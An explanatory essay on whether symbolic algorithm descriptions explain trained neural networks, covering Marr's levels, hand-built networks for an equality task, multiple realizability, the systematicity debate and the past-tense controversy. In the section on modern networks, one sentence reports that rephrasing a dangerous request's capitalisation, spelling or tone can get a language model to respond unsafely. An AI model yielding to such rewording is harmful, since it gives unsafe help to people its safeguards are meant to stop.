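# When algorithmic descriptions explain trained neural networks: multiple realizability and approximation

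## What does it mean to say that a trained network runs an algorithm?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical model made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. Large networks underlie chatbots and image recognisers. Training adjusts the connections until the network's outputs are good enough. The result is a very large collection of numbers, and nobody writes down the procedure that turns input into output. Researchers nevertheless describe trained networks in the terms used for ordinary programs, saying that a network "runs an algorithm", "stores a result and uses it later" or "manipulates symbols".

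Saying that a trained network runs an algorithm may explain why the network behaves as it does, or it may only be a convenient comparison. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) ask whether a human-readable symbolic algorithm could faithfully explain a complex network, meaning that it matches the network's process and does not merely sound plausible. They think a positive answer can provide guarantees about how the network will behave, while a negative one could raise doubts about whether it is safe to trust.

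### Units, weights and activations

Each unit in a network has a number called its activation. Each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that sets its strength. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the usual rule that the influence of unit *i* on unit *u* is the activation of *i* multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. Unit *u* adds up the influences that reach it, usually together with a constant called a bias, and passes the total through an activation function. For example, a step function with a threshold of 0.65 turns a total of 0.7 into an activation of 1 and a total of 0.2 into an activation of 0. Another common choice, ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

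Units come in layers. In a feed-forward network, activity runs in one direction, from an input layer through one or more hidden layers to an output layer. Two fully connected layers of 100 units each have 10,000 weights between them. The activations of a layer, written as a list, form a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A forward pass computes all the layers in order for a given input.

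Training usually starts from random weights. For each example, the procedure compares the network's output with the desired output and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Backpropagation, the method that made this practical for hidden layers in the 1980s, calculates how much each hidden unit contributed to the error and corrects the weights leading into it. The examples specify only the output, so any pattern of hidden activity that reduces the error is acceptable.

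### Symbols, algorithms and functions

A trained network contrasts with a conventional program. The neuroscientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* supplied much of the vocabulary for this subject, treats a representation as a formal scheme, meaning only "a set of symbols with rules for putting them together" (Marr 1982). The numerals 37, 100101 and XXXVII represent the same number in three such schemes. An algorithm is a finite sequence of definite steps that turns an input into an output. In classical artificial intelligence, the steps are rules that apply to strings of symbols according to their form. The Internet Encyclopedia gives the example of a rule that takes any sentence of the form "*p* and *q*" and returns *p*. Given "Fred likes broccoli and Sam likes cauliflower", it returns "Fred likes broccoli", and it works the same way whatever the sentence is about.

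A network does not visibly contain such strings, only activations and weights. Every network still runs an algorithm in a trivial sense, because the forward pass is a sequence of definite steps. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that without some interpretation of the network's internals, we can say only that the forward pass is the algorithm and the vectors are the representations. Since that is true of every network, it explains nothing about any particular one. Researchers who say that a network runs an algorithm normally mean something stronger, that its many multiplications and additions carry out a much shorter procedure with recognisable steps of its own.

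That stronger claim also goes beyond saying which function the network computes. A mathematical function pairs inputs with outputs. An algorithm is one way of getting from the inputs to the outputs, and most functions have many.

### Marr's three levels

Marr used a supermarket cash register to separate these matters. His top level, the computational level, covers what the device computes and why. The register adds, and addition is the right operation because, together, the conditions shoppers expect of a bill define addition: buying nothing costs nothing, the total doesn't depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are split into two piles, and a refund cancels a purchase.

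The algorithmic level covers the choice of representation and procedure. The register might use Arabic numerals, adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when the sum exceeds 9. It could instead use binary, which would require different steps.

The implementation level concerns the physical parts. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same algorithm as the register's transistors. Marr also mentions a computer made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that played tic-tac-toe using the standard unbeatable algorithm. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) makes the same point with Python code on one machine, C++ on another and a person sorting index cards by hand. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the possibility that systems with different inner workings carry out the same function or algorithm, and they have long argued over what it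 implies about minds.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's scheme to the networks behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The computational level is the most accessible, since people wrote the training objective. The paper places the units and weights at the implementation level, although at a still lower level a physical computer does the arithmetic. The algorithmic level is the difficult one because the representations and steps emerge from training instead of being chosen by a programmer, as they are in a conventional program, and no one has a listing of them.

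Ku and colleagues add that networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. An earlier version of the scheme, in Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had a fourth level between the two, which ties an algorithm to particular mechanisms but not yet to hardware. Weights and units fit rather naturally there. Whether a network runs a given algorithm is a question about how the procedure relates to the weights.

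### One task and three algorithms

The hierarchical equality task illustrates the problem. The input is four items in two pairs, and the answer is "yes" if the pairs stand in the same relation, both matching or both differing, and "no" otherwise. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) get a yes, and (A, B, C, C) gets a no. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) traces the task to the psychologist David Premack's work in 1983. Because the task asks for a relation between relations, psychologists have used it to test abstract thought in infants and animals. Some argued that success required a symbolic architecture and that neural networks would not generalise correctly.

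Suppose that each item is either 0 or 1, which leaves only sixteen possible inputs. Here are three ways to get the answer.

- **Comparing.** Check whether the first pair matches, check whether the second pair matches, then check whether those two results agree.
- **Counting.** Count the ones among the four items and answer yes if the count is even.
- **Looking up.** Keep a table with sixteen rows, find the row for the input and read off the answer.

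Three of the sixteen inputs, worked through:

| Input | First pair | Second pair | Answer by comparing | Number of ones | Answer by counting | Entry in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 0 | same | same | yes | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0 1 1 0 | different | different | yes | 2 | yes | yes |
| 1 0 1 1 | different | same | no | 3 | no | no |

The agreement holds for the other thirteen too. The two items in a binary pair match when the pair contains zero or two ones, and differ when it contains exactly one. The total number of ones is therefore even when both pairs match or both differ, and odd when one pair matches and the other differs.

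The procedures differ in their intermediate values. Comparing produces two, one for each pair, which sort the sixteen inputs into four groups of four. Counting produces a single number from 0 to 4, which sorts them into groups of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. Each procedure separates some inputs that the other groups together. Comparing groups 0000 with 1111 because both pairs match in each input, but their counts are 0 and 4. Counting groups 0011 with 0101 because each has a count of 2, but both pairs match in the first input and differ in the second. Looking up has only the row as an intermediate value, so it treats all sixteen inputs as distinct.

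Each of these procedures can be built as a network, but only one with a hidden layer. Telling whether two binary items match is "exclusive or" with the answers reversed, and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that a network without a hidden layer cannot compute "exclusive or".

A simplified version of a network that Geiger, Harding and Icard constructed by hand is enough for the comparison. It takes four binary inputs, *x*₁ to *x*₄. Four ReLU units in the first hidden layer compute *x*₁ − *x*₂, *x*₂ − *x*₁, *x*₃ − *x*₄ and *x*₄ − *x*₃, with negative results set to 0. The first two units are both 0 exactly when the first pair of inputs matches, and the other two are both 0 exactly when the second pair matches. The second hidden layer has two ReLU units. One subtracts the sum of the second pair's units from the sum of the first pair's, and the other does the reverse. The output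 adds their activations, giving 0 (yes) if both pairs match or both differ, and 1 (no) otherwise. For input 1011, the first hidden layer is (1, 0, 0, 0), the second is (1, 0) and the output is 1. For 0110, the layers are (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0), and the output is 0.

A counting network needs only one hidden layer. Its four ReLU units each add up all the inputs and subtract 0, 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The weights to the output are 1, −2, 2 and −2. For the input 1011, the total is 3, so the hidden activations are (3, 2, 1, 0) and the output is 3 − 4 + 2 − 0 = 1. For 0110, they are (2, 1, 0, 0) and the output is 2 − 2 = 0.

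The look-up network has sixteen hidden units, one for each row, with step functions. The unit for a row has a weight of +1 from every item that is 1 in that row and −1 from every item that is 0. Its threshold is just below the number of ones in the row, so only that row's input can switch it on. The eight units for the "no" rows connect to the output with a weight of 1.

### What behaviour leaves open

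The three networks output exactly the same number, 0 or 1, on each of the sixteen possible inputs, so no one could distinguish them by their inputs and outputs alone. They differ internally, even in how many units they have.

Cognitive scientists call two systems weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure to do so. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* concludes that research into the procedures of human cognition has to be done together with research into the brain processes that realize them.

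Behaviour can be evidence about procedure. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book, Marr observes that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. He and Tomaso Poggio had proposed two algorithms for the same computational problem, matching the images from the two eyes. Evidence from human perception did most to convince them that the brain did not use the first.

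A language model's errors can also be evidence about which algorithm it runs. Ku and colleagues describe tests in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, had to count the letters in a list. Its accuracy was 97% when the right answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. A procedure that went through the list one letter at a time should do about equally well on both, so GPT-4's behaviour alone casts doubt on the description "it counts the letters".

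But that kind of evidence requires errors, and a fully accurate network makes none on the binary task. Psychologists also rely on response times, but these don't help with a feed-forward network because it goes through the same layers of arithmetic for every input.

A richer set of inputs does rule out some explanations. In the version that Geiger, Wu and colleagues studied, each item is a vector of random numbers. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) uses the same task with four numbers per item, each between −0.5 and 0.5. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network on their version, and it answered perfectly on vectors that were not in its training data. The network can't have done this by counting ones, because the vectors have no ones to count, or by looking up remembered examples, because these vectors were not among them.

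Other candidates remain besides comparing both pairs. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also consider a procedure that checks whether the first pair matches and leaves everything else to the final step, and another whose only intermediate value is the identity of the first item. Both solve the task perfectly.

The remaining evidence has to come from inside the network, and networks are unusually open to inspection. Geiger, Harding and Icard begin by imagining a science of the mind in which researchers could record any neural activity in the brain and alter it at will. Researchers studying artificial networks very nearly have that access, limited mainly by computing power. But a complete record of activations is not in itself an explanation. The hand-built networks above are easy to read because someone chose the weights to carry out a known procedure. Nobody chooses a trained network's weights this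 way, so they may not be as easy to read.

Even if a network gets every answer right, more must be true before "it compares the pairs" explains those answers, because other procedures would have produced the same ones. One natural requirement is that the algorithm's intermediate values correspond to something in the network that helps produce the output. The theory of causal abstraction tries to make this precise by comparing the effects of changing an intermediate value in the algorithm with the effects of changing the corresponding part of the network. But someone still has to decide which correspondences are acceptable and how closely they must hold.

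## Does multiple realizability count against symbol-manipulation accounts of mind?

The three hand-built networks for the binary equality task give identical answers by different procedures. Some researchers now use the possibility of such differences to argue against symbol-manipulation accounts of mind, which hold that thinking consists of rule-governed operations on discrete, recombinable symbols. Philosophers first used multiple realizability for nearly the opposite purpose, to defend the idea that a mind is like a computer program.

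### Pain, octopuses and money

In the 1950s several philosophers proposed that sensations are brain processes in the same sense that water is H₂O. All water is H₂O and all H₂O is water, so such a theory needs one type of brain state for each type of mental state. Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that this match was unlikely. He claimed that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all be hungry or in pain, but that their brains probably differ too much to be in the same state when they are. For example, mammals have a cortex and reptiles lack one (Polger 2024, *Multiple Realizability*). Putnam thought a single counterexample would refute the theory. If a psychological term clearly applies to both a mammal and an octopus, but the physical-chemical state behind it differs between them, he wrote, the brain-state theory "has collapsed" (reproduced in the teaching notes *Putnam on identity theory*).

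Putnam favoured functionalism, which defines a mental state by its role rather than its material. Pain, for example, might be whatever state typically results from injury and leads to wincing and avoidance. Computers made this idea easier to accept, since the same program can run on different hardware. If mental states are like program states, then brains, silicon chips and some unknown alien substance could all have them.

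Fodor (1974) extended the argument to all the special sciences, meaning every science except basic physics. He challenged the common inference that psychological theories must reduce to physical ones because the subject matter of psychology is part of that of physics. Elffers (2019), in *Linguistics as a "special science"*, quotes his example of monetary exchange. People can pay with wampum (strings of shell beads), with dollar bills or by signing a cheque. Each payment is a physical event, but physics has no single category that covers them all. An economist can therefore state a generalisation about payments that the vocabulary of physics would not capture.

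Multiple realizability was very useful to psychologists who thought of the mind as a symbol-manipulating program. They could try to work out the program and leave neuroscientists to find out how the brain runs it.

### Systematicity and "mere implementation"

In the 1980s, researchers called connectionists began to model the mind with neural networks. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) agreed with them that minds contain representations, but disagreed about whether those representations have parts. In what Fodor and Pylyshyn called a Classical system, the thought that John loves the girl consists of symbols for John, loving and the girl, arranged in a certain way, and mental processes respond to that arrangement. In the networks of the time, a unit or group of units could stand for the whole thought without having any such internal arrangement.

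Productivity was one reason for preferring the Classical system. In principle, people can understand an unlimited number of new sentences, although memory and lifespan limit them in practice. A finite mind can have this capacity if it builds long expressions from a small stock of parts and has memory that can expand. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can have more memory tape without any change to its program, whereas adding units to a network changes its connections and so changes the machine itself. Connectionists replied that people's capacity isn't unlimited, since hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that other sentences with a repeating structure, such as one about a dog that chased the cat that ate the rat, are easy to follow.

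A connectionist could still refuse to grant an unlimited capacity, so they turned to an argument that doesn't need one. Someone who learned English from a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never like this. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity, and a grammar explains it. Suppose that English allows any sentence made up of a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase. With "John" and "the girl" as noun phrases and "loves" as the verb, exactly four sentences follow:

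- John loves the girl.
- The girl loves John.
- John loves John.
- The girl loves the girl.

A speaker who knows the rule knows all four sentences. If each sentence were an indivisible unit, knowing one would not bring knowledge of another, just as understanding "rabbit" does not bring understanding of "tree". They argued that the same holds for thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the two thoughts must have the same parts. They remarked that there seemed to be no other explanation.

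Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted networks as a way to implement a Classical system, and connectionists agreed that suitably wired units could do everything a Turing machine requires. But Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a theory of implementation might constrain psychology no more than biophysics or quantum mechanics does. They compared networks to the VAX, a computer of the period, which is physically a network through which excitation spreads but is a conventional computer at the level at which it processes representations. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) quotes their conclusion that a network's internal states would be "irrelevant for psychological theory". Multiple realizability now seemed to protect symbol accounts from network research as well as from neuroscience, because a network would be only one of many systems that could run the program.

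### The objection

The same idea can also be turned into an argument against symbol accounts:

1. The main evidence that minds manipulate symbols is behavioural: people recombine ideas, understand sentences they have never met and learn rules from a few examples.
2. Systems that do not manipulate symbols can behave in the same way.
3. If systems with and without symbols can both produce some behaviour, that behaviour does not show that a system manipulates symbols.
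4. So success at symbolic tasks does not show that a mind, or a network, manipulates symbols.

This argument applies multiple realizability at Marr's algorithmic level, since many kinds of program produce the same pattern of behaviour. Putnam and Fodor applied it at the implementation level, where one program can run on many kinds of hardware. Even if the argument is sound, minds might manipulate symbols, but anyone who claims that they do needs better evidence than success at the tasks.

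Premise 2 had few convincing examples in 1988. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that modern networks provide such examples, and go through three properties traditionally taken as signs of symbols.

Compositionality is the ability to build new combinations from known parts. Large language models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have appeared in their training data. Image generators can draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square. Griffiths and colleagues themselves call some of this evidence anecdotal and note that image generators still attach properties to the wrong objects. More controlled evidence comes from meta-learning, in which researchers train a network on many small learning problems. Each problem has a few training examples and a test,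 so the network learns to generalise from a few examples to new cases. Standard training on perfectly systematic data doesn't reliably produce systematic generalisation, even with newer architectures, but meta-learning improves it. In some of these experiments, meta-learned networks also captured the variety of people's answers better than purely symbolic models did, because people use shortcuts that depart from the rules.

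The clearest figure on productivity is that about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a syntactic structure found in none of its training sentences. Language models mostly follow the rules of syntax, so mistakes alone are unlikely to explain this novelty. The evidence for unlimited productivity is weaker. Many networks fail on sequences longer than those they trained on, although special training methods help. Griffiths and colleagues defend networks by pointing out that people fail on some long sentences too, as Fodor and Pylyshyn did in defence of human speakers.

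The remaining property is a learner's inductive biases, the factors that make it favour some generalisations over others when the data fit many. After learning that "1,2 → 3" is a valid string, one learner might guess that "3,4 → 5" is valid too, and another might guess "3,4 → 3". People's biases let them learn a language from perhaps 10 million to 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions. Language models are much less impressive when trained on only a human-sized amount of text. Meta-learning can narrow this gap too, and one network trained this way learned formal languages from few examples.

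Griffiths and colleagues do not claim that networks match people. Changing the capitalisation, spelling or tone of a dangerous request can still get a language model to respond unsafely, which is more piecemeal than systematic behaviour. They also stress that the networks learned from language, computer code and mathematics, all products of symbolic systems. They suggest that symbols belong at Marr's computational level, where they describe the problems that minds and networks must solve. Something closer to a neural network would then be the better account at the algorithmic level.

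### Do the networks lack symbols?

The evidence so far concerns systems that were not designed to use symbols. Premise 2 needs systems that do not manipulate symbols, but these systems could have acquired symbols in training. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, describe the two best-known positions on how neural networks relate to symbols. According to eliminativism, the success of networks allows cognitive scientists to replace symbols with network computation in their theories. On this view, symbolic theories may describe thinking roughly, but they don't describe the processes that actually take place. According to implementationalism, a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one internally.

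If implementationalism is right, premise 2 is true of no successful network, because each one is a symbol system. But an implementationalist can't establish this by pointing to the networks' success, because whether symbols can be inferred from behaviour is the point in dispute. Nor can an eliminativist show that a network has no symbols by pointing out that none are visible in a list of its activations. McCoy and colleagues reject both positions in favour of what they call limitivism, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1988. It holds that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but in practice realize them only approximately. Limitivism is one version of approximationism, the view that symbolic descriptions are approximately but not exactly true of networks. Griffiths and colleagues accept that networks might implement symbol systems and that the truth probably lies between the extremes.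 So their evidence supports the conclusion that if the networks have no symbols inside, symbol-like behaviour does not require symbols.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) raises a different difficulty. The 1988 challenge was to explain systematicity, and a network doesn't explain it just by behaving systematically. Symbol systems are systematic by default. A designer could build one that understood "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John" only by adding a conspicuous extra mechanism to block the second sentence. By contrast, a list of the four sentences that can be formed from "John", "the girl" and "loves" doesn't explain why every speaker understands exactly those four.

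This reply shows that premise 3 is too blunt. Behaviour that two hypotheses both allow can still favour the one that makes it more likely. Write the comparison as a ratio:

P(systematic behaviour | symbols) ÷ P(systematic behaviour | no symbols)

Systematic behaviour should multiply the odds in favour of symbols by the probability that a system with symbols would be systematic, divided by the probability that a system without them would be. Suppose, for illustration, that the first probability is 0.95. If the second is 0.05, the odds rise nineteenfold, but if it is 0.5, they less than double. Fodor and Pylyshyn could treat the second probability as tiny because they saw no other explanation for systematicity. The results on meta-learning and language models give some reason to raise it, though how far depends again on whether those networks contain symbols.

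The ratio may also differ between people and language models. Researchers have trained networks on roughly as much language as a child hears, and so far those networks lack strong symbolic abilities. Without some special bias, which might or might not be symbolic, systematic behaviour is therefore harder to learn from that much data than from trillions of words of text and code. So the objection is stronger against inferring symbols from a chatbot's fluency than against inferring them from a child's.

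*Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) similarly argues that broad capacities such as systematicity don't show that the underlying mechanism is a classical symbol system, because many other inner structures fit the same behaviour. Behaviour can still establish coarse facts about a mechanism. For example, a network that computes "exclusive or" must have a hidden layer.

### A wider range of evidence

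Defenders of symbols no longer rely only on those capacities. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The Best Game in Town*, defend the language of thought hypothesis, the claim that much thinking takes place in an internal, sentence-like system of symbols. They make little use of systematicity and productivity, partly because maps and other formats may also be compositional. Instead they list six properties:

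- discrete constituents, so that one can delete "square" from "pink square object" and leave the rest intact;
- independence of roles and fillers, so that "John" is the same symbol whether John loves or is loved;
- predicate-argument structure, as in "Mary is tall";
- logical operators such as "not" and "or";
- usability in automatic inference;
- abstract content, such as a symbol for bottles that specifies no particular shape.

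The argument is that these properties tend to occur together, which the language of thought hypothesis predicts and which would otherwise be surprising. No single property is decisive, and a system may lack some of them.

Much of the evidence for symbol manipulation comes from unexpected areas, such as object tracking and gut feelings. When people track several objects at once, they sometimes attach a remembered feature of one object to another. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues take this to mean that the mind stores the feature separately from the object, as it would store a predicate separately from a name. In an experiment by Kurdi and Dunham, people read that a green circle would mean that a fictional character called Ibbonif was trustworthy, and a purple pentagon would mean that he was malicious. They then saw one of the shapes. If their gut feelings about Ibbonif depended only on association,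 they should have stayed neutral, because both adjectives had appeared with his name. Instead, their feelings matched what the shape logically implied about him.

Two further studies compared symbolic models with rivals. Piantadosi and colleagues taught people invented words such as "wudsy", which might mean the tallest object that is either blue or green. Models with a full set of logical connectives better matched how people learned these words than models that relied on similarity to examples, and adding quantifiers like "all" and "some" to the models improved the fit again. Sablé-Meyer and colleagues asked French adults, French kindergartners and Himba adults without formal education to find the odd shape out in a group. A model that encoded shapes as a symbolic list of geometric properties resembled human performance more closely than the tested neural networks did.

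These results are harder to dismiss with premise 3 than plain success is, because the rival mechanisms predict different errors, response times or attitudes. But they are comparisons with particular rivals, and the rivals change. For example, Griffiths and colleagues cite meta-learned networks that reproduce human-like error patterns. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues grant that networks might come to match the human data, and might do so by implementing core features of a language of thought. If networks did match the data, behaviour alone wouldn't settle whether they implemented those features.

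### Does multiple realization actually occur?

Some philosophers doubt that minds provide many real cases of multiple realization. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued that Putnam's physical-chemical brain states were a "philosopher's fiction". Neuroscientists divide the brain into areas partly by function, so they often count areas in different species as the same. Two animals in pain may therefore be in the same brain state. In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024), McGrath and Russin reply that this argument can't extend to artificial networks. A notion of "brain area" loose enough to include silicon would rest on function alone, which would make brain areas multiply realizable.

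Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro's *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016) questions whether multiple realization is as widespread as philosophers have assumed. In a well-known test case, experimenters redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the animals could still see. Multiple realization requires the same capacity and a relevantly different realizer, and it is doubtful that the ferrets provide either. According to Polger, sceptics argue that the ferrets saw much less well than normal ones and that the rewired tissue had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex.

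That standard weakens premise 2 when applied to language models. Their broad abilities resemble people's, but their need for data and some of their errors do not, so it is unclear whether they have the same capacity as people and merely realize it differently. Still, the three equality networks show that one function can have several procedures, without any appeal to ferrets or octopuses. Trained networks also sometimes learn different algorithms for the same task.

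### Learning from the inside

McGrath and Russin reconstruct a further argument by Bechtel and Mundale. If mental states are multiply realized, neuroscience is irrelevant to psychology. But neuroscience has taught psychologists a great deal, for instance about vision, so mental states are not multiply realized. Fodor and Pylyshyn shared the first premise but argued from multiple realization to the irrelevance of networks.

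McGrath and Russin think that this shared premise confuses two kinds of autonomy. Ontological autonomy means that psychological kinds are not identical with physical kinds, and multiple realizability does support it. Methodological autonomy means that psychologists can and must study the mind without studying what realizes it. This doesn't follow from multiple realizability, because whether a mind could run on other materials has no bearing on how best to find out what it is doing in the material it actually runs on.

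They illustrate this with chess. People can play it on a board, on a computer or with coconuts in the sand, so being a pawn can't consist in being made of plastic or having a certain shape. Someone who already knows the rules learns nothing from the look of the pieces, but an observer who has to work out the rules can use it as evidence. If all the pieces in the front row have the same size and shape, that is a good clue that they move in the same way. The clue is still good when it is available, even though a set of coconuts might not provide it. Cognitive scientists are in the observer's position because they have to work out the rules of the mind.

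The chess example also shows a problem with the phrase "mere implementation". In the strict sense, implementing a system means realizing states and transitions that were fully specified beforehand, as they are in chess. Cognitive scientists rarely have such a complete specification. They use the word more loosely when they say that a network implements "compositional structure", which leaves many details open. McGrath and Russin accuse Fodor and Pylyshyn of using the loose sense to classify networks as implementations and the strict sense to conclude that there is nothing to learn from them. Even if a language model does implement syntactic structure, researchers can still ask which operations it uses and whether it could have learned them without built-in biases, and the answers might change the theory of syntax. McGrath and Russin argue that multiple realizability is no reason to study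 the mind purely from the top down, though they accept that there could be other reasons.

Changing a model's internal representations can provide evidence that its behaviour alone can't. Griffiths and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers extract a pattern of activation, called a function vector, while a language model works through a few examples of words and their opposites. When they insert the vector into an unrelated context, the model starts to produce opposites without any examples. McCoy and colleagues edited a model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" from the subject's adjective position to the object's. The model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". A look-up table of whole sentences would have no separate entry for "clever" to move, so an experiment like this can favour one mechanism over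 another even when their ordinary outputs agree.

Such findings can be narrow. Griffiths and colleagues note that one much-studied mechanism, which completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to …", breaks down after small changes in syntax. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a symbolic representation. McCoy and colleagues count a representation as symbolic if it systematically combines words with their positions, using an operation called the tensor product that multiplies their vectors together. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues say that networks of this type only simulate compositionality, because the original elements do not keep their identity in the product. Under suitable conditions, each element can be recovered exactly from the product, so the two groups could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a symbol must be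 present as a separate part or only be recoverable.

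## Can a symbolic description be approximately true of a network?

Approximationists agree with eliminativists that symbolic descriptions of networks are not exactly right. But they think these descriptions are useful because they are roughly right about the internal process.

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) is the classic statement of the position. The journal printed it with commentaries by critics, and several of the objections below come from those commentaries.

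### Exact laws for activations, rough laws for symbols

On Smolensky's view, the state of a network at any moment is a list of activations, and exact, complete equations determine how the activations change. A concept such as coffee corresponds to a pattern across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Laws about concepts therefore have to describe how whole patterns affect one another, and these laws will usually be incomplete, informal or imprecise.

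Smolensky compared this to the relation between classical and quantum mechanics. Newton's laws describe rigid bodies with definite positions and speeds, which strictly do not exist according to quantum theory. But modern physics also explains why Newton's laws work so well for heavy, slow objects. He concluded more generally that if a lower-level theory implies that some higher-level laws hold approximately in certain circumstances, then those laws give approximate explanations of what happens in those circumstances, and often they are the only explanations available.

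The philosopher Stephen Stich thought caloric, a fluid once used to explain heat, was a better comparison. Scientists concluded that it didn't exist when a better lower-level theory arrived, and Stich suggested that symbols might meet the same fate. Smolensky replied that scientists gave up caloric but kept thermodynamics, the higher-level theory of heat, whose laws were explained by the theory of moving molecules. He expected symbols, like rigid bodies, to turn out less solid than people had supposed, while laws about them kept their scientific standing.

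Smolensky listed several limits in which a network's behaviour becomes symbolic. One is the limit in which the patterns stored in a memory stop overlapping, and a very small network is enough to show how it works. Suppose that the network should respond to pattern **a** with **b** and to pattern **c** with **d**, where **a** and **c** are vectors of length 1. A standard choice of weights gives any input **x** the output

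(**x**·**a**) **b** + (**x**·**c**) **d**

The dot product **x**·**a** multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, which measures how much they overlap. Since **a**·**a** is 1, the input **a** produces

**b** + (**a**·**c**) **d**

If **a** and **c** do not overlap, the output is **b**, and the rule "**a** retrieves **b**" is exactly true. If their overlap is 0.1, the output is **b** plus a tenth of **d**, so the rule is nearly right, and the equation gives the size and direction of its error.

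The rule fails when there is more overlap. Let **b** be (1, 0) and **d** be (0, 1), and suppose each output unit switches on if its total exceeds 0.5. At an overlap of 0.6, the totals are (1, 0.6), so both units switch on and the network returns a blend of its two memories. At an overlap of 0.1, the totals are (1, 0.1), so only the correct unit switches on. In that case the rule is exactly right about the final output, though slightly wrong about the totals.

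### The English past tense

The best-known argument over rules and networks concerns the English past tense. On the symbolic account, speakers have a general rule ("add -ed"), a list of exceptions such as "went", and a principle that exceptions override the rule.

In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network with no such rule or list to turn the sound of a verb's stem into the sound of its past tense. Each unit stood for a short sequence of sound features, such as the "unvoiced, unvoiced, voiced" sequence at the start of "stay", so no unit stood for a verb or the ending. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Connectionism*, the network trained first on a set with many irregular verbs and then on 460 verbs, most of them regular. It learned those 460 in about 200 rounds and generalised fairly well to others.

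"Add -ed" captures a good deal of this. The network extended the ending to regular verbs it had never met, and partway through training it also put the ending on irregular verbs, as children do. But the rule misses a good deal too, as four of the network's forms illustrate:

| Verb | English | "Add -ed" | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| send | sent | sended | sent |
| break | broke | breaked | broked (during training) |
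| ping | pinged | pinged | pang |
| mail | mailed | mailed | membled |

A list of exceptions would account for "sent", but not for the network's sensitivity to families of irregular verbs, such as "blow" and "blew", "fly" and "flew". Neither the rule nor the list produces "broked", which has the regular ending on an irregular stem. "Ping" sounds like "sing" and "ring", and the error "pang" would be expected if the patterns for these verbs overlap as **a** and **c** do in the memory network.

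The rule also leaves out how the network's knowledge of one verb depends on the others. Children often say "went" correctly, later switch to "goed" or "wented", and then return to "went". Smolensky explained this by changes in the weights of a network that has no separate entry for "went". The weights that produce "went" work well while the network knows few other verbs, but they fail once many regular verbs push the output towards "-ed". More training then strengthens the connections that cancel the ending for "go".

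Steven Pinker and Alan Prince rejected both the network and this explanation. In a critique published in 1988, they estimated that the network ranked the correct past tense first for only about 67% of English verb stems, a figure that *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018) repeats. In their commentary on Smolensky, they added that people don't produce blends like "membled". The network also couldn't give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses, since the two stems sound the same. Hockey fans say that a player "high-sticked" an opponent, not "high-stuck", because the verb comes from a noun, and a network that works only with sounds can't take that into account. They also denied that children start to say "goed" because regular verbs come to dominate what they hear, since the proportion of regular verbs doesn't change at that point. A child who has just acquired a rule would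 make the same errors.

These are strong reasons to doubt that this network is a good model of people. But the 67% doesn't measure whether "add -ed" is approximately true of the network, because a network that produced "sended" would get English wrong while following the rule. Still, errors like "pang" and "membled" on ordinary regular verbs suggest that the rule was a rather poor approximation even where it should have worked best.

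*Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* tested a later design, the encoder-decoder, which encodes the whole stem and then generates the past tense from that encoding. This network avoided most of the failings that Pinker and Prince had listed, and outperformed a non-neural model of the kind they favoured. So those failings came from one early design, not from networks in general. But accuracy on regular verbs doesn't show whether a network implements the rule exactly, approximates it or does something else.

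### Looking for symbols in one system

An approximationist can accept the multiple realizability objection that symbol-like behaviour is poor evidence of symbols. The approximationist claims that, in a particular network, patterns of activation combine and affect later processing roughly as symbols would. This claim does not depend on how other networks produce the same outputs.

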